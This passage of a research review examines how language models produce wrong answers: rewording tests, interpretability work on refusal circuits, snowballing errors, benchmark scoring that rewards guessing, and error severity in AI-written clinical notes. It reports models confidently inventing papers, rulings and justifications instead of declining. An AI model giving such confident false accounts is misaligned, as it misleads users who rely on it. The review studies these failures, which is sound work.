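The values centre near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases contain no general hint. But if rewording typically makes the right answer no more probable, some of the correct answers may be due to chance, since the model already had a small probability of giving them. A particular paraphrase could still help with a particular question, even with an average near zero.

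Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. But this test has the same problem, since a model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may just guess Paris. As a control, they paired questions that asked for the same type of answer, and gave each model both the right opening and the opening of the other question's answer, such as "L" for London. They chose pairs to whose openings the model had assigned about equal probability.

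The models abandoned their first answer at similar rates after both openings (74% and 78% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B), but they continued the right opening more confidently in 60–67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. The models must therefore have stored something about the right answers. Still, the preference is modest, and many of the corrected answers could be guesses.

A similar control would work for rewordings. Researchers could choose a plausible wrong answer in advance, say 1952, and count how often the model gives it. If the model gave 1952 as often as the correct answer, 1954, its correct answers would be no evidence that it had stored the year.

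A fact the model has stored may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know it. When 13–17% of rewordings produce the right answer, wrong answers outnumber right ones by at least about five to one, and the user has to choose between them. The model's confidence doesn't help much in choosing. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 different first characters, two thirds of the questions got at least one correct answer, but the model was usually more confident in its original wrong answer.

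### Why another study found no effect of phrasing

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests comparing two wordings of each question, one close to the source text and one more natural. These results are compatible with the finding that rewording the question corrects most wrong answers, although they seem to contradict it.

A model might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly under each of two wordings, but not exactly the same 50. If a researcher looks only at the 50 questions that the model failed under the first wording, the model will have answered some of them correctly under the second, and rewording will appear to help even though neither wording is better. This selection leaves out the questions that went from right to wrong. Kim and colleagues select their questions this way, so their 62% doesn't mean that rewording makes a model more accurate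 overall.

Calderon's team also used a stricter standard for knowledge, which the typical semantic illusion would not meet. They chose facts that are hard to guess, asked each question eight times and required a majority of the gradable answers to be correct.

Their results suggest that rewording misses some stored facts as well. Models recall a fact less reliably when the question reverses the order in which the source text gives it. A model may correctly answer where Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. The reverse questions were no harder when the models only had to pick the answer from a list. A paraphrase can't reverse a question, because that would change the answer. An error can therefore count as a confabulation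 even though the model gives the same fact correctly when asked in the other direction.

The rewording test also misses facts that a model can reach by reasoning before it answers, because the test's instructions ask for a bare answer. Among models designed to reason first, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those they hadn't stored. The test therefore probably errs both ways. Lucky guesses add to the semantic illusions, and facts the model could reach by thinking or from the other direction add to the confabulations.

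### An older meaning of "confabulation"

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense, for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes the wrong one (G12D). Under the 2026 rule, that error would be a semantic illusion. The 2024 paper explicitly excluded answers that are consistently wrong because of false training data, but those answers would usually count as confabulations under the 2026 rule.

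The older definition fits the method it came with. The researchers sampled ten answers to a question, grouped those with the same meaning and measured how widely the answers spread across the groups. In a simplified version, with $p_i$ as the share of answers in group *i*, semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If seven answers are 1954 and three are 1945, the entropy is 0.88. If all ten are 1945, the entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten were right, so the method can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. If the ten answers include several different wrong years, the entropy is high, and the error is a confabulation in both senses.

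Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy based on the exact wording, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, scored 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that a large share of the tested models' mistakes were arbitrary.

The meaning of "hallucination" varies just as much. In Kim and colleagues' audit, 35% of papers used it for a confident or plausible error, 40% for any factual error, 21% for text unfaithful to its source, and 4% for output that contradicts itself.

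The audit also recorded whether each paper checked if errors persist when the prompt is reworded. By its count, 48 of the 91 papers treated new knowledge or retraining as at least partly necessary to fix hallucinations, and 41 of those had not made this check. The omission is less serious for many of the 41, which only introduced test sets or studied tasks such as summarisation, where the question hardly arises.

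### How the labels relate to retrieval errors, fabrications and severity

The rewording test shows whether the right answer ever appears, while Wang's raters judged what the wrong answer contains. A semantic illusion or a confabulation can therefore be either a retrieval error or a fabrication, even though semantic illusions suggest that the model has the fact and confabulations suggest that it lacks it.

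| | Some rewording brings out the right answer | No rewording does |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval error** | The model dates *Brown* to 1945, then to 1954 | The model gives a wrong year for *Brown* every time |
| **Fabrication** | The model invents a title for a historian's first book, then gives the real one | The model invents a title every time |

Retrieval errors may still be recoverable more often than fabrications, as Wang's term "retrieval" implies. If most wrong dates persisted however the question was reworded, that would be evidence against the term, though not conclusive, because a model can also fail to reach a stored fact under every wording. Neither study applied both sets of labels to the same answers.

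TriviaQA and SimpleQA mostly ask for names, places and dates, and wrong answers to such questions are usually real names or possible dates. Most of the confabulations in the study were probably retrieval errors in the sense used here, so the 36% figure for confabulations shouldn't be read as a rate of fabrication.

The test is also hard to apply where fabrication is most likely, because it needs a question with one known answer. If a user asks who wrote the majority opinion in the non-existent *Ellery v. Marston County School Board*, there is no right name for rewording to bring out. If a lawyer asks for rulings that support an argument, many answers could be right, and a model might list two real cases and an invented one.

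Kim and colleagues label errors without grading their severity, so a date that is one year off counts the same as an invented statute. If a model misses a minor date by a year in all 30 rewordings, the error is labeled a confabulation, though it would score only 0.5 on the ERRORQUAKE scale. If the model invents a statute but names the real one when asked again, the error is labeled a semantic illusion, even though the first answer would score 4.0.

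Combining the two methods would not take much work. The models in Wang's study have open weights, and rewording the question behind each of his 519 human-scored answers ten times would produce 5,190 new answers. The results would show whether the right answer is harder to elicit after a severe error than after a mild one, and whether that holds for retrieval errors and fabrications separately.

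## What happens inside a model when it misremembers and when it invents

The rewording test compares only a model's answers, but researchers have also measured its internal activity and found that wrong answers arise in at least two ways. Some depend on a strong but misleading association with the person or thing in the question, while others barely depend on such an association and are closer to a blind guess. This division doesn't match the one between retrieval errors and fabrications, because either process can produce a wrong date or an invented title. The two main internal studies didn't grade errors by severity, so their results can't directly confirm or refute Wang's claim.

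### The default refusal and what suppresses it

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. Most single neurons respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so the team trained a substitute for part of the network. It is made of 30 million "features" that often respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The team worked out which features strengthen or weaken each other, then tested these connections by changing the features in the original model.

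When the researchers gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball", which was a guess because the name is unknown. When they asked about Batkin's sport in a chat, the model responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no such sports figure.

The team traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any chat activate this group, so the model declines by default. Unfamiliar names activate the group more strongly. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which weaken the "can't answer" group, and the model says "Basketball".

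| Request | Usual response | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthened "known answer" features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weakened "known answer" features | Sometimes gives a word like "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthened "unknown name" features | Not enough to make it decline |
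| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he did not write | Weakened "known answer" features | Eventually declines |

The last two rows show how a half-known name can lead to a false answer. Batson is one of the study's authors, and his name didn't activate the "known answer" features. Karpathy is a prominent AI researcher, and his name activated several of them, though less strongly than Jordan's. That was apparently enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model didn't recall any of his papers. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write.

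A rater who saw only the text might call this a retrieval error, since the paper is real and only the author is wrong. "Michael Batkin plays chess" is a fabrication. Yet both answers appeared after something suppressed the refusal. The circuit seems to affect whether the model answers, and the content of a wrong answer depends on what else the model has stored.

The researchers had to change the features far beyond their ordinary levels to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are successes. The Karpathy answer is the only spontaneous chat error they analyse in this part of the study.

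*Do I Know This Entity?* also supports the general idea. It identified patterns of internal activity that mark whether a model recognises an athlete or a film. Changing these patterns made the model decline questions about known subjects or invent attributes of unknown ones. The patterns came from a model without chat training, but they also affected refusals in the chat version, so chat training may have linked refusal to a familiarity signal that already existed.

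It's less clear how this would work for invented court cases. A lawyer who asks for rulings on school segregation mentions only familiar things, and the model itself supplies the name *Ellery v. Marston County School Board*. The Karpathy request is the closest example, since the model had to supply a title, but there Karpathy's familiar name suppressed the refusal.

### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

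A model can also give a wrong answer when it has stored the right one. Calderon and colleagues sorted facts into five profiles, using only the models' answers with and without the original passage. A fact could be missing altogether, stored and recalled directly, stored and recalled only with thinking, or stored and never recalled. In the fifth profile, which was rare, the model hadn't stored the fact but got it right with thinking, perhaps by inference or luck.

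The strongest models could not recall 11–12% of facts even with thinking. GPT-5.2 had stored more than 70% of the facts it failed to produce.

The gap between storage and recall was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages and 63.3% from the obscure ones. These rates imply that it had stored about 35% of the obscure facts but could not recall them, while 5.5% were missing. About six in seven failures on obscure facts were therefore failures of recall, by the study's strict standard of four correctly answered questions.

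This makes it risky to assume that a model invents an answer because it lacks the fact. But the team graded all wrong answers alike, so we can't tell from these figures whether a model that failed to recall a fact gave a wrong detail or made something up.

The team also asked why thinking helps with such simple facts. Thinking might make a model's answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right by luck. If so, a model asked the same question eight times should more often get at least one answer right, but it shouldn't become more consistent. Models trained to think did become more consistent, so variety can't be the whole explanation. The larger Gemma 3 models, which were only instructed to reason step by step, more often got at least one answer right but became less consistent, as expected if their guesses were more varied.

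Calderon and colleagues conclude that, in models trained to think before answering, thinking mainly helps to reach a stored fact. This seems more likely than the models working the answer out from other facts, because the questions needed no chain of reasoning and thinking helped far less when the fact wasn't stored. The conclusion is reasonable, but it is inferred from the models' answers and doesn't identify the internal step that fails.

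### Errors with and without a learned association

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined internal activity in two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They turned 12,293 facts from Wikidata, a public database, into unfinished sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

Earlier research had described how a model completes a prompt about Obama's birthplace with "Honolulu". A model processes text in a series of layers. The early layers build information about Obama at the position of his name, attention (the mechanism that moves information between words) carries it to the end of the prompt, and the upper layers extract the city. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) had traced wrong answers in older models to components in the lower and upper layers.

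Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the probabilities of the next word changed. If $p_i$ is the probability of word *i* before the block and $q_i$ its probability afterwards, the measure, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

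The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and, with this logarithm, 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 80% as Obama's birthplace, and this falls to 10% when it can't use his name. If we count all other words as one alternative, the divergence is about 0.40. For a little-known person, the name may have so little effect that the probability of "Portland" as the birthplace falls only from 6% to 4% without it, a divergence of about 0.002.

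The researchers called an error "associated" if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Their example of an associated error is Chicago, because Obama's name and the city often appear together in text. Only 16% of Llama's wrong answers were associated.

The model produced associated errors through much the same internal process as correct answers. Corrupting its activity at the subject's name, or at the end of the sentence, strongly affected both but had much less effect on unassociated errors. The team then tested whether different signals could separate wrong answers from right ones. The table gives the scores for Llama, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect separation.

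| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity at the end of the sentence | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Internal activity at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The signals detected unassociated errors well and associated ones poorly or not at all. Mistral showed the same pattern. Methods based on disagreement between repeated answers also detected associated errors poorly.

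The high scores for unassociated errors are partly a result of how the team sorted the errors. Errors went into this group because they relied little on the subject's name, so a detector that picks up this reliance should separate them from most correct answers. The low scores for associated errors are more informative, because a signal of truth itself could have separated these errors from correct answers even though both rely on the name to a similar degree. The tests found little evidence of such a signal, though a better detector might find one.

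The cutoff is also debatable because roughly half of all correct answers fall below it, unless a few extreme values distort the average. Some "unassociated" errors must then rely on the name about as much as many correct answers do, so the true share of association-driven errors could be well above 16%.

Training a model to decline questions had the same problem. The researchers trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had led to unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training did not help it distinguish associated errors from correct answers. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that had led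 to them only to 33%.

Associated errors are most common on popular subjects, where a reader is likely to trust the model. For the least popular subjects, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors, so nearly three in ten errors were the kind that is hard to detect.

The distinction between associated and unassociated errors doesn't match the one between retrieval errors and fabrications. Wrong birthplaces for Obama and for an obscure person are both wrong details about real people, so a rater would give them the same label. When the model has to name someone's father, though, its guess can be a person who never existed. Unassociated errors may include most fabrications, in which case fabrications would be easier to detect from internal signals than many wrong details. This is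 a guess, because Cheang and colleagues didn't classify the text of the answers.

Their sentences would also be poorly suited to studying severity, because each requires a single fact, and a wrong birthplace is about as bad whether it came from an association or a guess. A useful test would need long answers with errors of very different severity, and raters who didn't know the results of the internal measurements.

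### How later text builds on an early error

A model's own earlier words are part of the text it continues, so one mistake can make others more likely. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4. They asked whether any US senator had represented New Hampshire and attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 said yes and supported its answer with the false claim that John P. Hale had done both. In a new session, it correctly said that Hale had attended Bowdoin College, so it had the right fact available.

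The experiment used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about senators, prime numbers and flight connections, chosen to be hard to answer in one step. ChatGPT and GPT-4 almost always began with "yes" or "no", before any working. ChatGPT was right 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 17%. Every wrong answer came with a false justification. When the researchers asked about these justifications separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%.

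The results for prime numbers may overstate how often models recognise their own mistakes. A model that tends to say "no" would deny both that 9,677 is prime and that 13 divides it, and so would appear to have recognised its mistake. The other two sets don't have this problem, because the models had to say "yes" first and "no" later.

Telling the models to think step by step removed the errors about senators and reduced the error rates to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. The remaining errors were still linked. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, it made a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked separately, sometimes because an early step in its working was wrong. These models are old, and current ones often reason before they answer, so the original rates no longer describe the state of the art.

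*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes snowballing to associations like those behind Cheang's errors. A false premise or an earlier wrong answer strengthens the link to another false statement. In the paper's example, mentioning *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely.

Newer measurements on long answers are compatible with the idea that one mistake can lead to another. In Chakrabarti's study, larger Qwen3 models were more likely to make an unsupported claim right after another one. But errors would also cluster if a model knew little about one part of a topic. Zhang's test is better evidence that the earlier mistake causes the later one, because it checks whether the model rejects the same claim when the earlier mistake isn't in its context.

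Snowballing could link severity to fabrication without any special process for inventing things. A model that dates *Brown* to 1945 might add that the court was responding to an event that year, then invent a quotation to match. What began as a wrong detail would become an answer containing a fabrication, which would score at least 3.5 on the ERRORQUAKE scale. This may also be what Wang's raters meant by "amplification". Testing this link would require grading the severity of each claim in order, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do.

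### Why training rewards a confident guess

The "Pickleball" answer is an expected result of the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text plausibly. A sentence about someone's sport usually ends with a sport. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this training leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true.

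Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones. In simplified form, the result is

$$\text{error rate when writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate when classifying}$$

Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday and nothing else hints at it. A model can then do no better than chance at telling the true date from false ones, so its error rate on that task is 50%. The formula gives an error rate close to 100% for writing the birthday, which is correct because 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. The approximation assumes that there are many more false answers than true ones and that the model's probabilities roughly match the training text. A related result implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% wrong after this stage.

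Two examples in the paper show how the same lack of knowledge can produce different kinds of error. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. When they asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, each gave a false one. The wrong dates are retrieval errors, while the made-up titles are fabrications. The difference comes from the question, because a guessed date is always one of 365 real dates, but a guessed title is usually one that nobody has written.

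Later training could teach a model to decline, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal suggests that it sometimes does. But Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so even a guess with a one in ten chance scores better on average than declining.

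They propose deducting points for wrong answers. If the test should reward an answer only when the model is more than *t* confident, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), and the expected score of an answer is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The expected score of answering is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point when *t* is 0.5 and 9 points when *t* is 0.9. For a *t* of 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3. The table shows the expected score of answering; declining always scores 0.

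| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that knows only that the Supreme Court decided *Brown* in the 1950s should guess a year in the first case and decline in the other three.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". This supports their point about tests, but it doesn't measure how much the tests influence training. Developers can score answers differently in training than in published results, and the paper has no experiment in which changing the scoring reduced errors.

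A penalty also works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it's right. Cheang's results suggest that the probability of the answer is a useful signal for unassociated errors but not for associated ones. If a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 80%, it should still answer under a penalty of 3. Better scoring would therefore probably remove many blind guesses but leave most of the confident, association-driven errors.

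Kalai and colleagues say that their theoretical model doesn't distinguish errors of different magnitude. But its penalty for wrong answers could vary with severity, since a penalty of *k* points makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *k*/(1 + *k*). If a wrong date lost 1 point and an invented ruling lost 9, a language model should give a date only when it is more than 50% confident, and name a ruling only when it is more than 90% confident. The researchers say penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the user and the task.

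### How often current models answer wrongly instead of declining

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, scores a model by subtracting its percentage of wrong answers from its percentage of correct ones, which corresponds to Kalai's penalty with *t* at 0.5. In late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only 4 of 40 models scored above zero, and the best score was 13. By April 2026, the top score on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, was 33. In September, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first with 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 43.

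Subtracting the index from the percentage of correct answers gives the percentage of wrong ones. The table shows the result for the most accurate model on each of the two 2026 leaderboards, with rounding errors of about one point.

| Model and date | Correct | Wrong | Declined or only partly answered | Wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
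| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

When Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one about three times out of four. GPT-6 Astra was wrong on at most about 21% of the questions, since its accuracy was no higher than 65%. These are hard questions on specialist subjects, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Artificial Analysis has moved to version 1.1 of the benchmark, which may account for part of any change over time.

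Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than GPT-5.5 because it gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. The index doesn't show which kinds of error became rarer, because it deducts one point for either a wrong year or an invented statute.

The last column of the table shows what Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate, which can mislead when read alone. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. It almost never gave a wrong answer to a question it couldn't answer correctly, but a model that declined every question would score 0%.

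## Clinical notes: invented statements and omissions graded by consequence

Doctors checking AI-written clinical notes can grade each error by the harm it could do to the patient. This grade doesn't depend on whether the model made something up, so it can test Wang's claim without the circularity of the ERRORQUAKE scale. In two studies of such notes, statements with no basis in the consultation were more likely to be serious than omissions were. But omissions were so common in one of the studies that they made up 77% of the serious errors. Wang's taxonomy has no category for omissions.

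### Checking notes against transcripts

An AI scribe drafts a note for the medical record from a conversation between a doctor and a patient. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied this task with GPT-4 in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They ran 18 experiments on 25 consultations each, changing the prompt or the steps of the process between experiments. Nearly all the transcripts came from PriMock, a public set of mock primary care consultations. The experiments produced 450 notes with 12,999 sentences.

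Two doctors, from a group of 50, compared each note with its transcript. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. They marked a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant and the note left it out. "Major" errors could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and all others were "minor". A senior clinician settled disagreements.

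Under this definition, an invention can be minor. One note advised rest and the painkiller Advil, which the transcript didn't mention, and the doctors called this minor. Another note contained an urgent referral to the emergency department that nobody had discussed, and the doctors called this major. Both would score at least 3.5 on the ERRORQUAKE scale because they are confident inventions.

The doctors checked the notes against the transcripts, not against the facts about the patient. In one case, they marked an assessment as a minor fabrication because the doctor in the transcript had never stated it, though they noted that it was accurate. A study of factual errors, such as Wang's, wouldn't count that assessment because it was true.

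### Four types of hallucination

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences (1.5%), and 84 of these (44%) were major. Asgari and colleagues divided the hallucinations into four types. The examples come from the study.

| Type | Number | Share | Example | Severity of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication: information that isn't in the transcript | 82 | 43% | An urgent referral that nobody mentioned | Major |
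| Negation: denial of a relevant fact | 56 | 29% | "No other significant symptoms", for a patient who felt tired and hot | Major |
| Contextual: separate topics mixed up | 33 | 17% | Mould in the patient's home recorded as mould at work | Minor |
| Causal: a cause that nobody stated | 20 | 10% | Chest pain described as "possibly stress related" | Major |

None of these is strictly a retrieval error, because the model had the transcript in its prompt. The contextual errors come closest, since in those the model got a detail wrong about something real.

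The most direct test of Wang's claim would be to compare how often fabrications were major with how often the other three types were. The team charted the types by severity, but neither the text nor the supplement gives the counts, and the totals don't settle the question. Fabrications would have to account for at least 37 of the 84 major hallucinations to have a higher rate of major errors than the other types combined, and the totals allow any number from 0 to 82.

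The limited evidence is mixed. Asgari and colleagues consider negations the most concerning type, because a reader who finds two contradictory statements may not be able to tell which is true. They base this on a judgement about how people read notes, not on a count. However, fabrications appeared mainly in the plan section, which sets out the next steps for colleagues and patients. The published percentages imply that about 40 of the 84 major hallucinations were in that section. An invented instruction may be dangerous mostly because of where it appears, in which case a distorted one would be too.

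The types also overlap. The supplement uses one sentence, about a chronic cough "possibly exacerbated by smoking", as an example of both a fabrication and a causal error. The sentence "No other significant symptoms" is a negation, but it also leaves out the tiredness. The count for each type therefore depends partly on how the doctors chose between labels.

### Why most major errors were omissions

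The doctors marked 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences (3.5%) as omissions, and 286 of these (16.7%) as major. A hallucination was therefore 2.6 times as likely to be major as an omission. But there were nine times as many omissions, so they made up most of the major errors:

$$\frac{286}{286 + 84} \approx 77\%$$

A single hallucination in a note gives a doctor more reason to worry than a single omission does, but a hospital that wants to reduce the number of major errors in its records should probably start with omissions.

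About three quarters of the major errors in these notes wouldn't fit naturally under any of Wang's six labels. In one of the study's examples, a patient said their heart had been racing since the morning, but the note didn't mention it. The doctors called this error major because palpitations would have pointed to a different diagnosis. Every sentence in such a note can be true, so a rater who looks only for false statements would miss the error.

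The severity of an omission also depends on the patient. When notes left out smoking status, the doctors called the omission major for a patient with chest pain who smoked two packs of cigarettes a day, but minor for a patient with asthma who didn't smoke.

The 16.7% depends heavily on what the doctors considered relevant. If they had ignored half of the minor omissions as too trivial to record, 29% of the remaining omissions would have been major, and the gap between omissions and hallucinations would have shrunk. The 77% wouldn't have changed, because it includes only major errors.

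However, the 77% depends on the unit of counting. The doctors counted omitted transcript sentences, and one fact in a conversation often takes several sentences, such as a question, an answer and a follow-up. If each major omission took two sentences on average, there would be 143 omitted facts instead of 286, and omissions would make up 63% of the major errors.

### How much the prompt changed the mix

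The totals combine very different experiments. The table shows four for which the paper gives the number of major errors in 25 notes.

| Experiment | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Omissions as a share of major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 86% |
| 5: model lists the facts first, then writes the note | 25 | 47 | 65% |
| 8: structured prompt with revised style rules | 1 | 10 | 91% |
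| 11: fixed output format with style rules | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| All 18 experiments | 84 | 286 | 77% |

Experiment 5 alone produced 30% of all major hallucinations. Without it, 43% of hallucinations would be major and omissions would make up 80% of major errors, so the main contrast doesn't depend on this one failed experiment. But the range from 0% to 91% shows that the mix of errors isn't a fixed property of the model. Experiment 6, which used an early version of the prompt in experiment 11, had 61 major omissions. The later version added instructions such as recording every relevant negative finding, always stating whether the patient has allergies, and using only certain headings. After these changes, major omissions fell to zero and total hallucinations fell from 4 to 3.

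Each experiment had so few major errors that its percentages are rough. The experiments also largely reused the same consultations, so if GPT-4 tended to omit a particular fact, the doctors may have counted that omission many times.

The totals also appear to include 25 notes from experiment 17, in which clinicians rather than GPT-4 wrote notes from the transcripts. Their notes contained slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's notes in experiment 8, but fewer omissions. People also add things that nobody said when they write up a consultation, so an unsupported sentence in a note doesn't always reflect a failing specific to language models.

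All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes clinical notes, although the paper declares no competing interests. Two of them reviewed all the annotations and scored the impact of the errors. The paper doesn't report how often the two doctors agreed. The company has an interest in low error rates but less reason to make either hallucinations or omissions look worse than the other, so the contrast is probably more reliable than the rates. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, and newer models may produce a different mix of errors.

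### Errors in notes from real visits

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with Wang's severity bands. In the summer of 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, tried an AI scribe in their clinics and reviewed 356 of its 7,545 draft notes. They recorded whether each note had an omission, a hallucination (something "made up by the AI"), an accidental inclusion (real information from the visit that the scribe got wrong or attributed to the wrong person) or bias. They then rated each problem from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it).

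In this survey, a hallucination differs from an accidental inclusion much as a fabrication differs from a retrieval error, though again the source is a conversation and not the model's memory. The published counts give the following shares at each level of severity, with the few cases of bias making up the rest.

| Severity rating | Number of errors | Omissions | Accidental inclusions | Hallucinations |
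|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 57% | 24% | 16% |
| 2 | 34 | 50% | 21% | 29% |
| 3 | 36 | 33% | 25% | 39% |
| 4–5 | 23 | 30% | 22% | 39% |

Hallucinations made up a larger share of errors as severity rose, as fabrications did in Wang's study. They were also the largest group in the top band, at 39%, which happens to be Wang's figure too. Because nothing in this scale refers to invention, these results are better evidence for his claim than his own table is.

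The rest of the pattern differs from Wang's. He found no fabrications among the mildest errors, whereas 16% of the mildest errors in Taylor's study were hallucinations. The physicians even gave a 0 to one note in which the scribe had inserted advice about substance abuse that the clinician never gave. The share of accidental inclusions hardly changed with severity, while Wang's share of retrieval errors fell from 71% to 14%. Omissions, which Wang didn't count separately, made up a smaller share of Taylor's more severe errors.

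The physicians gave a rating of 3 or higher to 56% of the hallucinations, 42% of the accidental inclusions and 30% of the omissions. The samples are small, but a simple significance test suggests that the difference between hallucinations and omissions is unlikely to be chance. The difference between hallucinations and accidental inclusions, which matters more for Wang's claim about fabrications and retrieval errors, could easily be chance.

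The ratings were also subjective. Each physician judged notes from their own visits, typically about four hours later, and nobody else rated the same notes. As in Wang's study, the same person judged both the kind of error and its severity, so a physician annoyed that the software made something up may have rated that error more harshly.

Omissions made up only 30% of the most serious errors in Taylor's study, compared with 77% of the major errors in Asgari's. A likely reason is how the doctors looked for omissions. Asgari's doctors went through the transcripts sentence by sentence and found 3.8 omitted sentences per note. Taylor's physicians had to notice from memory that something was missing, and reported omissions in only 18% of the notes. Taylor's survey also recorded at most one omission rating per note, however many facts the note left out. Taylor's stricter standard of seriousness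 doesn't explain the difference, because including errors rated 3 raises the share of omissions only to 32%.

### Medical advice

Omissions look even worse in studies of medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They compiled 4,249 actions that a model might recommend, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (failing to take it could cause severe harm). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed on that level.

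In the first version of the study, which covered 31 models, omissions made up 50.2% of all harmful errors and 76.6% of the severe ones. From these shares, we can calculate how much more likely an omission was to be severe than a harmful recommendation (an error of "commission"):

$$\frac{0.766 / 0.502}{0.234 / 0.498} \approx 3.2$$

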